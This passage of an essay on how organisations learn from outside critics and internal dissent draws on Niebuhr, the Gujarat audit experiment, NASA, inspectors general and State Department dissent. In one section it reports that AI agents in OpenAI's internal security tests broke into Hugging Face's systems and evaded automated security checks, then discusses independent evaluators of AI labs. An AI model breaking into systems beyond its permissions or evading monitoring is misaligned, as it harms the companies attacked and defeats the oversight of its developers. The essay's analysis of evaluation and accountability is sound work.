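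His secular admirers accept his diagnosis without his belief in God. The Carnegie Endowment's paper on restraint presents his critique of American exceptionalism to foreign policymakers, who can use it whether or not they are religious. Morton White, as reported above, had already asked in 1952 why anyone needed Christian doctrine to learn from failure.

Niebuhr is right that people who judge a nation solely by its own ideals will miss some of its faults. But they can find a different standard without appealing to God. The European statesman saw that American idealism was itself a danger because he lived in a weaker country. The doctors in the drug company's case needed only their patients to judge the company by. These critics have their own interests and none sees everything, but a nation that listened to several of them would learn much that its own ideals had hidden.

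Faith can also be the source of a nation's pretension. Niebuhr himself says Americans had "a religious version of our national destiny", in which God founded their nation to give mankind a new beginning. He answers that people know the true God only when they are aware of some contradiction between God's purposes and their own. This excludes self-congratulating religion, but it makes his claim hard to test, because any faith that fails to humble a nation doesn't count as the right faith.

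He has a better case about motives. An outside critic can tell a powerful nation that it is wrong but cannot make it want to listen. Someone who believes that God judges his country has a reason to listen even to a critic he could safely ignore. A secular person may have such a reason too, if he thinks that the people his country affects matter as much as his compatriots do. But religion has probably given more people the habit of confessing. *Sins of the Nation*, a study of political apologies, argues that formerly religious practices can contribute to secular politics. So the remedy needs a standard that the nation did not set and some citizens who care about that standard, and faith is one source of both.

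### What critics, dissenters and admissions would have to supply

An institution that cannot count on contrition might still get some of the same benefits from three more ordinary sources. The argument so far indicates what each source would have to do, but not how well it works in practice.

Outside critics would have to judge the organisation by a standard it did not choose, and tell it about harms its members would rather not see. They need access to the facts, and they must not depend on the organisation's favour. They also need some means of making it respond, or, like the European statesman, they will be too weak to correct it.

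A dissent channel gives members a protected way to tell their leaders that a policy is wrong. Members may recognise the group's pretensions sooner than outsiders because they have shared them. The channel would have to carry their objections to someone with the authority to commit the group, and protect them from accusations of disloyalty. A confidential form that went to the head of testing would be of little use to a scientist at the drug company who believed the doctors.

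An admission of error would have to state what the organisation did and what false opinion of itself led it to do so. Someone entitled to speak for the group would have to make the admission, and it would have to come with repair and a limit on future conduct. It would also have to bind that person's successors, because a company has not committed itself to anything if its next chief executive can take it all back without any colleague protesting.

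## When do outside critics correct an organisation?

In *The Irony of American History*, Niebuhr recounts a conversation with a European statesman who feared that nobody would be able to correct America. The man was grateful to America for saving Europe from communism, but he also feared that Europe might become an American colony. Niebuhr advised his readers to understand such fears, even when they seemed unjust, because power tempts everyone who has it.

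An outside critic needs access to the facts, independence and the power to get a response. The statesman was short of at least two of these. He was not quite independent, because his country relied on American troops, and Washington would lose little by ignoring him. A critic does not have to be friendly to correct an organisation, though Niebuhr thought a critical but friendly observer was best able to see an irony. For example, a hostile auditor with accurate figures can correct a factory.

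Critics can sometimes correct an organisation even while they depend on it. Europeans persuaded the United States to change its plans for rearming West Germany while they still relied on American protection, because the United States needed their agreement on that question.

### Who pays the auditor?

In the Indian state of Gujarat, auditors had access to polluting factories for years but did very little good. Since 1996 the state has required its dirtier factories to submit a yearly pollution audit. An auditor visits three times a year, takes readings and sends a report to the factory and the state regulator, which can fine or close the factory. The rules looked strict because auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years running, and could lose their certificates for false reports.

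But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, report that a plant could buy an audit for as little as 10,000 rupees (about $200), less than it cost to take the readings. The regulator believed the reports were useless and barely reviewed them. Factory owners then went to court to abolish the audits, arguing that the regulator ignored them.

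The researchers and the regulator ran a two-year experiment with all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. For half the plants, chosen at random, they changed four things:

- Each plant had to use an auditor assigned to it at random.
- The auditor received a flat fee from a central pool, high enough to cover real measurements.
- Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings.
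- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the engineers'.

Under the old rules, 29 per cent of audits falsely reported readings below the legal limit. For particulates, a harmful air pollutant, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit, but 59 per cent did, according to a summary of the study by Duflo and colleagues. Under the new rules, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to pass a reading that should have failed. The plants then cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit.

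Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported more truthfully about the plants that could not dismiss them. So the trouble was not simply that Gujarat had too many dishonest auditors. The factory owners presumably cut their emissions because they expected the regulator to get accurate reports. They did not have to repent, and they may have thought as well of themselves as before.

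Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes together, so they cannot say how much each contributed. They also warn that the results may not carry over to other industries or countries. Pollution is unusually easy to audit because a second team can measure the same chimney and compare the numbers, but nobody can check a judgment about a spacecraft's safety that way.

### NASA after two inquiries

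The space shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing all seven astronauts. Cold weather had stiffened the rubber seals in one of its booster rockets. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had advised against the launch the night before, and their managers had overruled them. The presidential commission that investigated the accident concluded that the managers did so to accommodate NASA, a major customer. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, found that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000, while working engineers put it nearer 1 in 100.

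The commission had advantages that the European statesman lacked. President Reagan had appointed it, NASA had to answer its questions in public, and the shuttles did not fly again for 32 months. NASA redesigned the joint that had failed and, as the commission had recommended, created a safety office at its headquarters whose head reported to the agency's administrator.

In February 2003 a second shuttle, Columbia, broke up on its way back to Earth, and seven more astronauts died. A piece of insulating foam had hit the wing during launch. Foam had come loose on many earlier flights without causing a disaster, so managers saw it as a maintenance problem. During the flight, engineers asked for pictures of the wing but did not get them. NASA had now lost two shuttles in 113 flights, a rate far closer to the engineers' estimate than to the managers'.

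The board that investigated the Columbia accident reviewed the earlier reforms. The new joint had worked, but the safety office had not worked as the commission intended, because its head had no direct authority over safety staff elsewhere in NASA. Those staff were funded by the programmes and centres they were supposed to check. The board concluded that NASA's culture had as much to do with the accident as the foam did.

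A redesigned joint keeps working even if people forget why it matters, but a safety office needs money and authority every year from people whose schedules it disrupts. The 1986 commission could not ensure that the office kept getting them, because the commission had disbanded after delivering its report.

### Inspectors general

A government can try to prevent such fading by making the critic permanent. In 1978 the United States Congress passed a law placing inspectors general inside large federal agencies. They audit spending, investigate misconduct and have a legal right to see the agency's records. They report to Congress as well as to the agency's head, who can add comments but cannot rewrite the findings. A president may dismiss them but must notify Congress 30 days in advance and, under a 2022 law, give detailed reasons for each dismissal.

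On 24 January 2025, four days into his second term, President Trump dismissed about seventeen inspectors general by email, without giving Congress the notice and reasons the law requires. Eight of them sued. In September 2025 a federal judge ruled that Trump had broken the law but declined to reinstate them, because he could have given notice and dismissed them again a month later.

In February 2025, Trump also dismissed USAID's inspector general, whose office had reported the day before that the administration's cuts had made it hard for the foreign aid agency to track its aid. Any later inspector general would have noticed the timing, though it doesn't prove why Trump dismissed him.

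Inspectors general had better access than almost any other critic, and the agencies they criticised could not remove them. But the president could, and Congress did not enforce the protections it had written. A critic's independence therefore depends on whether others are willing to defend it when the critic reports something unwelcome.

### Six days at OpenAI

AI developers have had outside critics for several years, and those critics' work increased sharply in the summer of 2026. In July, during internal security tests, agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers.

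Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI disclosed its part five days later, according to monkfrom.earth's *The OpenAI Hugging Face Breach*. The public therefore first heard about the intrusion from the victim, much as doctors were the first to report the injuries in the case of the imaginary drug company.

OpenAI then brought in outsiders. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the security firm CrowdStrike helped validate its findings, and two AI safety nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, assessed how the models had behaved. Three researchers who spent six days on OpenAI's premises produced METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It came out on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own report (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). OpenAI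 redacted nothing important to the researchers' conclusions, apart from exceptions that they noted.

The researchers could therefore check part of the story themselves. They found that the agents had evaded automated security checks at both companies and made less effort to avoid people, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

But they had too much material and too little time. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes their admission that they had to "heavily delegate" their analysis to AI agents, whose judgment was significantly worse than that of human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. The version Redwood Research published also limits the investigation to events between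 26 June and 13 July, so it could not show whether anything similar had happened earlier in the year.

A few days of reading records also could not settle why OpenAI's training had produced agents that behaved like this. METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. The Decoder thinks these investigations would need the ability to run the models involved and reproduce the behaviour, complete transcripts, interviews with staff, and automated searches of the training data for similar cases.

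The law did not give outsiders a way to scrutinise the intrusion. The European Union requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to its AI Office. But The Next Web points out that this duty begins when a company puts a model on the market, and OpenAI attributed the intrusion mainly to an internal research model that it never released.

For the same reason, outsiders who test only finished products would have missed the problem. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes this argument for placing evaluators inside companies during development. Apollo, which tests whether AI models deceive their developers, had an interest in the conclusion because it hoped to supply some of those evaluators, but the argument is still right about this case.

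### What the companies promised

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, promised to let independent evaluators work inside his company with roughly the access of an employee, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same. At the end of the month both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the companies that signed pledged to work with "independent external auditors or evaluators". CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) noted that nobody had settled who would fund these evaluators, what they would see or who they would report to.

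Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the negotiations who said that, as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports.

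Ten days later Anthropic announced much better terms for METR. Six METR employees have office space, company hardware and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They still cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can question publicly without revealing what Anthropic removed. Newer evaluators get less access, and those on Anthropic's lowest tier need approval to publish anything.

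OpenAI named its first four assessors on 16 November: METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes work on the alignment of its models (whether they do what their developers intend) and on the systems that monitor them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is unusually frank about the terms. Transluce's staff get six weeks with a handful of models and selected internal tests. They may ask for more, which OpenAI can refuse, and they will publish their requests and OpenAI's refusals. Transluce says this is not comparable to "employee-like" access.

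The table sets these arrangements beside the reformed audits in Gujarat.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the critic | Who pays | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat after the reform | Random assignment | A central pool | The auditor reports to the regulator |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR's donors | METR, subject to redactions it can dispute publicly |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Unsettled in early October |
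| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI, which also approves each staff member | Transluce takes no fee, and OpenAI covers computing costs | Transluce, subject to redactions and a ban on results about internal-only models |
| White House accord | Each company | Left open | Left open |

In every AI case in the table, the company chooses its own critic, as the factories did before the reform. A law could change this, and Illinois legislators have taken up a bill, SB 315, that addresses audits of AI developers. Whether any such law works will depend heavily on the same details. A law that requires an audit but lets each company pick and pay the auditor will reproduce the rules that failed in Gujarat.

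The sharpest disputes have been about access to staff. Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* reprints a complaint from Sydney Von Arx, the founder of an AI safety research group, that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that there are no standards yet for this kind of work.

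The timing made this worse, because in October OpenAI had dismissed three employees for mishandling sensitive information, and two of them said publicly that they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. CNBC reports that OpenAI disputed this. Even if OpenAI is right, staff who believe the two men will be careful about what they tell evaluators.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that the arrangement does not meet Altman's September promise. His conclusion is hard to dispute on the published terms. OpenAI presents the pilots as fulfilling the accord, which calls for much less than Altman promised.

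### What METR found at Anthropic

The best evidence about AI developers so far comes from METR's reviews of Anthropic, which began before the September promises. Anthropic publishes risk reports that assess, among other things, how much AI is speeding up the company's research. This matters because very fast progress could produce dangerous abilities before anyone has prepared for them. In May, METR (2026) judged that one report did not adequately support its conclusion about this risk. The report relied partly on a staff survey, and METR thought the survey was too small and its questions too crude to reveal much.

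METR then spent eleven weeks, from mid-August to late October, examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its researchers. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

In its public report in August, Anthropic acknowledged a considerable speedup from AI but put it at less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how this differed from the private version, which METR could also read. There, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered it more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less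 than two".

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July models were low. It also considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

This was a real correction. Anthropic's public wording was defensible but more reassuring than its private reasoning, and only an outsider who had read both could point this out. METR had access and was independent enough to publish an awkward result, even though Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that month.

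However, readers cannot check the result themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The evaluators admit that the public has to rely on their judgment far more than would be ideal (uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reprints the passage in German).

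It is less clear that METR's findings will change what Anthropic does. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and promised a further report with new safety measures in the following weeks. METR cannot order Anthropic to slow down, but it can embarrass the company, which may matter to investors. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if the findings have little influence on development decisions.

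There is even less to judge at OpenAI. Transluce's staff were not due to start their six weeks there until early December, so their findings cannot appear before 2027.

### Secrecy, capture and cost

McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints in full. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing exactly what drives the speedup would show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the danger METR is worried about.

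He may well be right, and as he acknowledged, the information is also worth a great deal of money to Anthropic. But his argument applies to publishing the evidence, not to showing it to someone who can act on it. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which OpenAI describes as independent. A public regulator outside the organisation under review could receive the same version, keep the secrets and order changes.

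Critics who depend on a company may also go easy on it. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, but METR's *Featured Research* discloses that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and free use of their models, which they could withdraw. Other evaluators have closer ties. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Accenture, the first embedded evaluator that Anthropic named, already runs a joint business group with Anthropic. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that nobody with such ties should do the job. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion, and thinks Goodfire's assessment looks much like contract work.

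METR's record shows that critics sometimes speak up about organisations they depend on. But auditors in Gujarat became more truthful when the rules changed, which suggests that it is risky to rely on the character of particular evaluators. AI companies could pay into a common fund and let someone else assign the evaluators. However, only a handful of small organisations can do this work, so assigning them at random would make little difference, and an evaluator who falls out with two or three companies has no others to work for.

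The size of the task is another obstacle. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs: "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He pointed out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners and decades of established procedure. Six researchers with an employee's access also have to read as much as an employee does, and will spend much of their time keeping up.

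A small team can keep a large company honest by checking a sample, but only if the team picks the sample. The engineers in Gujarat repeated only a fifth of the readings, which contributed to a successful reform. They chose that fifth at random and arrived unannounced, so a factory could not clean up one chimney and neglect the others. By contrast, OpenAI knows in advance which training run METR will examine and which internal tests Transluce will see.

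### Whose standard?

Niebuhr also worried that critics usually judge a nation by its own ideals. AI evaluators mostly do the same. METR asked whether Anthropic had crossed a threshold that Anthropic itself had written, and Apollo Research proposes that evaluators should verify or refute developers' safety claims. This is useful because a company that fails its own test has no excuse. But an evaluator with this brief will not ask whether the threshold is in the right place, or whether a company that sincerely believes in its caution should be building such systems at all.

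Courts and legislatures can apply standards that the companies did not write. California sued OpenAI in the same week that OpenAI announced its assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports the attorney general's claims that the Hugging Face intrusion was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", and that OpenAI puts growth ahead of safety. These are allegations, and a state's lawyers have their own reasons for bringing a famous case. But OpenAI did not choose these critics and cannot approve their staff. If the case goes ahead, a judge can also order OpenAI to hand over documents it would not have shown to an assessor.

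## Do internal dissent channels change decisions?

An outside auditor has to ask for documents that some employee wrote. When an organisation is making a mistake, a few of its members often know first, but leaders tend, as Niebuhr said, to see internal criticism as disunity. To counter this, some organisations have made disagreement official by appointing someone to argue the other side or giving every employee a protected way to write to senior leaders.

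### Voice and exit

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people can either leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice, when an organisation they belong to or buy from gets worse. He had been puzzled that Nigeria's railways stayed bad although lorries competed with them. The customers who cared most about good service had switched to lorries, so the railways' managers no longer had to listen to them. Losing these customers mattered little to the managers because public money covered the railways' losses.

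Easy exit can weaken voice, but managers can also ignore people who will never leave. Voice is therefore strongest when people can leave but hesitate to do so. Hirschman thought loyalty often produced this hesitation.

Suppose one scientist at the imaginary drug company believes the doctors who report injuries. If she resigns quietly, the company loses the person most likely to keep raising the injuries. If she stays and her managers know she would never resign, they can hear her out and keep selling the drug. She has the most influence when they want to keep her but think she might resign and say why.

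### The house dissenter

Many officials in the American government doubted the Vietnam War, but they changed very little. In *How Could Vietnam Happen?*, Thomson (1968) drew on his experience as an East Asia specialist at the State Department and the White House between 1961 and 1966 to explain this as the "domestication of dissenters". Dissenters wanted to stay in the group and their colleagues wanted a clear conscience, so the colleagues made them feel at home.

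When George Ball, the under secretary of state, began to express doubts about the Vietnam War, his colleagues encouraged him to become the in-house devil's advocate and asked him to speak from time to time. Thomson supposed that Ball felt he had fought for what was right, and that the others felt they had given his side a full hearing. The war continued to escalate. President Johnson is said to have greeted Bill Moyers, another doubter, with "Well, here comes Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". Thomson admits that he was pleased when his own boss called him his "favorite dove".

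Hirschman discussed Thomson's essay in his book and added that an official dissenter becomes predictable, so colleagues can discount his objections before he speaks.

Ball could have resigned in protest, but officials rarely do. Thomson blamed what he called the "effectiveness" trap, in which an official gives way on one issue so that people will listen to him on the next, and stays in his job because he might still prevent a few bad things. An American official who resigns also has no equivalent of the back benches, where a former minister in a parliamentary system can carry on the argument.

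The White House also used its doubters for public relations, because they were good at soothing people who shared their doubts. One of Thomson's colleagues, who had worked on Indochina since 1954, spent three quarters of his working days on public relations. Thomson had to prepare a pamphlet called *Why Vietnam*, and fought unsuccessfully to add a question mark to the title.

Thomson grants that things might have got worse faster if Ball had kept quiet, and a participant's memoir isn't enough to settle the question. In other cases he describes, objections never reached Washington. Diplomats remembered that Senate committees had pilloried colleagues for reporting frankly from China in the 1940s, and the ambassador in Saigon refused to approve cables that were candid about the South Vietnamese government's weaknesses. A protected channel might have got those reports past the ambassador, but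 it would not have helped Ball, who could already speak to the president.

### Assigned critics and real ones

Everyone knew Ball believed what he said, but his colleagues had turned his dissent into a role. Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at Berkeley, has tested whether turning dissent into a role makes a difference, and she describes two of her experiments in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018).

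In the first study, people in groups of four discussed by computer how much to pay the victim of an injury. Everyone favoured a low sum. Each participant then read messages that seemed to come from the other three but had been written in advance by the researchers. In some groups, all three agreed with the participant. In others, one of them argued for a high sum, which was presented either as his real opinion or as the result of the experimenter asking him to play devil's advocate. His arguments were the same in both cases.

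Afterwards the participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a real dissenter produced more thoughts of their own and considered both sides. Those who had faced a devil's advocate mostly thought of more reasons why they had been right, although the technique is meant to make people consider why they might be wrong.

Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, then tested a case similar to Ball's. Groups of four discussed a management problem over eight rounds, and one member, who worked for the researchers, dissented from a script. In one condition she simply gave her opinion. In the other three she was assigned the role of devil's advocate, and the group either did not know her real opinion, knew that she disagreed with what she was arguing, or knew that she agreed with it. People who had faced the plain dissenter came up with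 more solutions and more creative ones. The devil's advocate had no significant effect in any of the three conditions, even when the group knew that she agreed with what she was arguing.

Nemeth suggests that people do not bother to engage with someone who is playing a role, because they cannot change that person's mind. This fits Thomson's story well, since once Ball's colleagues had given him the role, they no longer had to win the argument with him or wonder what would happen if they lost it.

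The "authentic" dissenters in both studies were pretending to disagree and worked from a script, so what helped was the group's belief that someone disagreed with them, whether or not anyone did. The studies counted thoughts and proposed solutions, and did not show that anyone reached a better decision. The participants also had no jobs to protect and no long history of irritation with the dissenter.

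In *Productive conflict in group decision making*, Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002) put 201 employees and managers from businesses and public bodies into groups of three. In some groups all three members had privately preferred the same option, and in others one member had preferred a different one. Some groups of each kind also used a devil's advocate. Genuine disagreement did more than a devil's advocate to stop groups from mainly seeking information that supported the option they already favoured. Confidence partly explained this effect, which suggests that people look harder for contrary evidence when a colleague's disagreement has made them less sure of themselves.

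An assigned critic can still help. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey, 2009), three-person groups divided money between two alternatives over several rounds. Groups whose members really disagreed and who also used a devil's advocate were less inclined to keep backing a losing alternative. Perhaps the formal role gave the person in the minority an excuse to speak, or made the others wait until he had finished.

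Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of the older experiments was more favourable to assigned critics. It compared them with a weaker alternative, in which a group receives an expert's recommendation and nobody challenges it. Valacich and Schwenk's *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects* summarises that research as showing that groups did better with either a devil's advocate or dialectical inquiry than with unchallenged expert advice. In dialectical inquiry, the critic has to offer a rival plan as well as objections.

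These findings are compatible. A board that would otherwise approve a plan without argument may gain from appointing a critic, but it will probably gain more from finding a colleague who already thinks the plan is wrong. Such a colleague is harder to work with, and De Dreu and Weingart (2003) cite several studies that link team conflict to lower productivity and satisfaction. This helps explain why managers prefer an appointed critic, who stops objecting when the exercise ends.

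Even a group that listens to a sincere critic may go ahead as planned. The Catholic Church created the office of devil's advocate in 1587 to argue against proposed saints, and abolished it in its traditional form in 1983. When the Church later considered Mother Teresa for sainthood, it invited the journalist Christopher Hitchens, who believed she was a fraud, to argue against her. It heard his argument, decided it was irrelevant and made her a saint. Nemeth suspects that he still improved the scrutiny of the evidence.

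### The State Department's Dissent Channel

The best-known attempt to collect sincere dissent came out of the same war. *The State Department Dissent Channel*, by Berndt and Holzer, reports that in 1970 more than 50 American diplomats signed a letter opposing the invasion of Cambodia, and it leaked to the press. President Nixon called a senior official in the middle of the night and demanded that he fire them all, but the department kept them on. In February 1971 the department announced that officers could submit dissenting statements "without fear of pressure or penalty", and over the next fourteen months it turned this promise into a formal Dissent Channel.

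The State Department's written rules on dissent are generous. *Dissent Channel* (1998), a chapter of the department's manual, opened the channel to all employees who are American citizens, at home or abroad, for disagreement about substantive policy. This excluded the foreign nationals who work in American embassies, some of whom know the host country best. A supervisor, even an ambassador, cannot stop or alter a message, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2011).

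Dissent Channel messages go to the Policy Planning Staff, the secretary of state's own think tank, which passes them to the secretary and other senior officials. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Department of State's "Dissent Channel"*, its staff have two working days to acknowledge a message and 30 to 60 to send a substantive reply. Dissenters are therefore entitled to a review and an answer, but nobody has to act on the dissent. The head of a forum for younger officers objected to this limit when the department first drafted the procedure in November 1971.

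The department's files hold 404 messages that employees sent between 1972 and 2017, an average of almost nine a year, with a record of 33 in 1977. That is few for a department with thousands of employees, though Berndt and Holzer point out that most disagreement takes place in ordinary meetings and memos, and that the channel is for people who have tried everything else.

### What happened to the messages

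The early results were discouraging. In April 1971 Archer Blood, the consul in Dhaka, allowed his staff to send a telegram protesting American silence while the Pakistani army killed civilians in what is now Bangladesh. The policy did not change, and Washington recalled Blood. In 1974 Thomas Boyatt, who ran the office for Cyprus, filed a dissent against Henry Kissinger's policy there. He lost the job within days, according to the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Dissent in the Foreign Service*. He waited five months for a reply, which only acknowledged that his message had arrived. His career recovered after Kissinger left.

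Dissent messages have since become group petitions. In June 2016, 51 diplomats called for American air strikes against the Syrian government to force it to negotiate. John Kerry, the secretary of state, met some of them, but President Obama kept to his policy. Dissenters are not always humbler than the officials they challenge. These diplomats had more faith than the president in what American force could achieve, and they, rather than he, may have been under an illusion.

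In January 2017, about a thousand people reportedly signed a dissent message against President Trump's order barring travellers from seven mostly Muslim countries. The Syria message had been the largest until then, according to The Nation's *The History of the State Department's Dissent Channel*. The White House press secretary said the signatories should "get with the program" or go. The administration replaced the order only after judges had blocked it, and the Supreme Court upheld a third version in 2018.

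The cable from the embassy in Kabul came closest to a warning leaders could have used in time. In July 2021, 23 staff members warned that the Afghan government could fall soon after American troops left, and urged the department to speed up the evacuation. Kabul fell a month later, and the evacuation was chaotic. Antony Blinken, then secretary of state, told the Senate that he had factored what he read into his thinking and actions. But the department was already preparing flights for Afghans who had worked with Americans, so it is hard to say what the cable added.

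In 2023 the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee threatened to hold Blinken in contempt unless he let Congress see the cable, and Blinken agreed. The American Conservative's *Blinken's Breach of Faith* called this a betrayal, because the department had always held that employees would stop using the channel if outsiders could read their messages. This is a real drawback, but outsiders who can't read a warning can't ask why the leaders ignored it.

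In March 2025 more than 700 people signed a dissent cable to Secretary of State Marco Rubio opposing the dismantling of USAID. The Bulwark obtained a copy and reported on it in *Hundreds of State Dept. Officials Sign Dissent Cable*. The administration closed the agency anyway, though The Foreign Service Journal (2026) credits the cable with prompting congressional inquiries. The diplomats' professional association later gave ten of the cable's authors an award. One of them, Andrea Capellán, said in the journal that Rubio had publicly denied that the cable existed. Another author, Eric Burkett, was proud to have signed, "no matter how fruitless it appears to have been".

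The channel still formally exists, and the State Department's *Post Organization* (2026), a part of its manual revised in April, repeats the promise that staff may use it without fear of pressure or penalty. But who receives the messages matters more than these rules. According to Hindustan Times' *State Department legal adviser latest among high-level departures*, the head of policy planning until late October 2026 was Jeremy Lewin, who had been instrumental in dismantling USAID. A diplomat who wanted to object to what had happened to foreign aid would have had to write to his office.

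### Influence or containment?

Berndt and Holzer insist that the channel has an impact. They say messages have prompted reviews, changed timetables and influenced how leaders thought about the same problem years later. Both have worked for the department, and Holzer used to oversee the channel. They do not name a policy that a message reversed, and the recent files that might document one are classified.

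Hannah Gurman, a historian of American diplomacy, takes a much darker view, treating the channel in *The Dissent Papers* as a way of containing dissent. She had earlier called it "the other plumbers unit", after the team that Nixon's White House set up to stop leaks. Some of the history supports her. The department's first instructions said that dissent should stay "in-house", at least initially, and within weeks the *New York Times* suggested that the purpose was to curb leaks. The administration meanwhile told the public that the channel would give ordinary diplomats more influence on policy, a claim that *The Foreign Service Journal* called a distortion in 2011.

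If the channel was meant to contain dissent, it has failed in the most prominent cases, since the messages on Syria, the travel ban and USAID all reached the press. Inviting hundreds of people to sign a careful statement of what is wrong with a policy also produces a document well suited to leaking. Any pressure these messages put on the government came through newspapers and Congress rather than through the official reply.

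The public record probably makes the channel look less effective than it is. People leak a message when they expect the government to ignore it, whereas one that quietly persuaded an assistant secretary to change a visa rule would stay confidential. Some messages have plausibly worked this way. But there is no good evidence that the channel has ever persuaded a president to abandon a policy he was committed to. Niebuhr's ironies mostly concern policies of that kind, on which leaders have staked their good opinion of themselves.

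### Israel's permanent devil's advocates

Israel went further than the State Department by employing people to disagree. Before the war of October 1973, Israeli military intelligence was convinced that Egypt would not attack until it had better aircraft, and that Syria would not attack without Egypt. Analysts explained away the signs of an attack until shortly before it began. Afterwards the service set up a small department to challenge its own assessments, known in Israel as *Ipcha Mistabra*, an Aramaic phrase from the Talmud meaning roughly "the opposite is more likely".

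The unit has advantages that Ball lacked. Its members are experienced officers, and their papers can go straight to the head of military intelligence and to political leaders. They are supposed to examine unlikely dangers even when nobody else is worried. But they are like the assigned critics in Nemeth's experiments, because everyone who reads their papers knows that it is their job to disagree.

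On 7 October 2023, Hamas, the Palestinian group that ruled Gaza, attacked southern Israel and killed about 1,200 people. The army and the government had believed that Hamas did not want a war. According to Israeli press reports, the head of the devil's advocate unit had sent warnings in the weeks before the attack, but senior officers did not act on them.

These reports need careful interpretation. A unit that exists to raise alarms will have raised one before almost any disaster, so readers also need to know how often it warned of attacks that never came. If it did so every few months, a general could not reasonably have mobilised the army each time. That would be a weakness in the arrangement as well as in the general.

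Sincere dissent fared no better. The *New York Times* reported that an analyst in the army's signals intelligence unit had warned in July 2023 that a Hamas exercise closely matched an attack plan Israel had obtained more than a year earlier. A colonel praised her work but dismissed the scenario as imaginary, and she argued back. In laboratory experiments, people who faced a sincere dissenter began to consider that they might be wrong, but unlike Israeli officials, they had not spent years building a border policy on their beliefs.

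### What protects employees of AI developers

Employees of AI developers have had to fight for the right to disagree in public. In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Because people had to leave quietly, OpenAI gave up most of what it might have learned from their departures. Sam Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to the shares. The company then dropped the terms and released most former employees from their promises.

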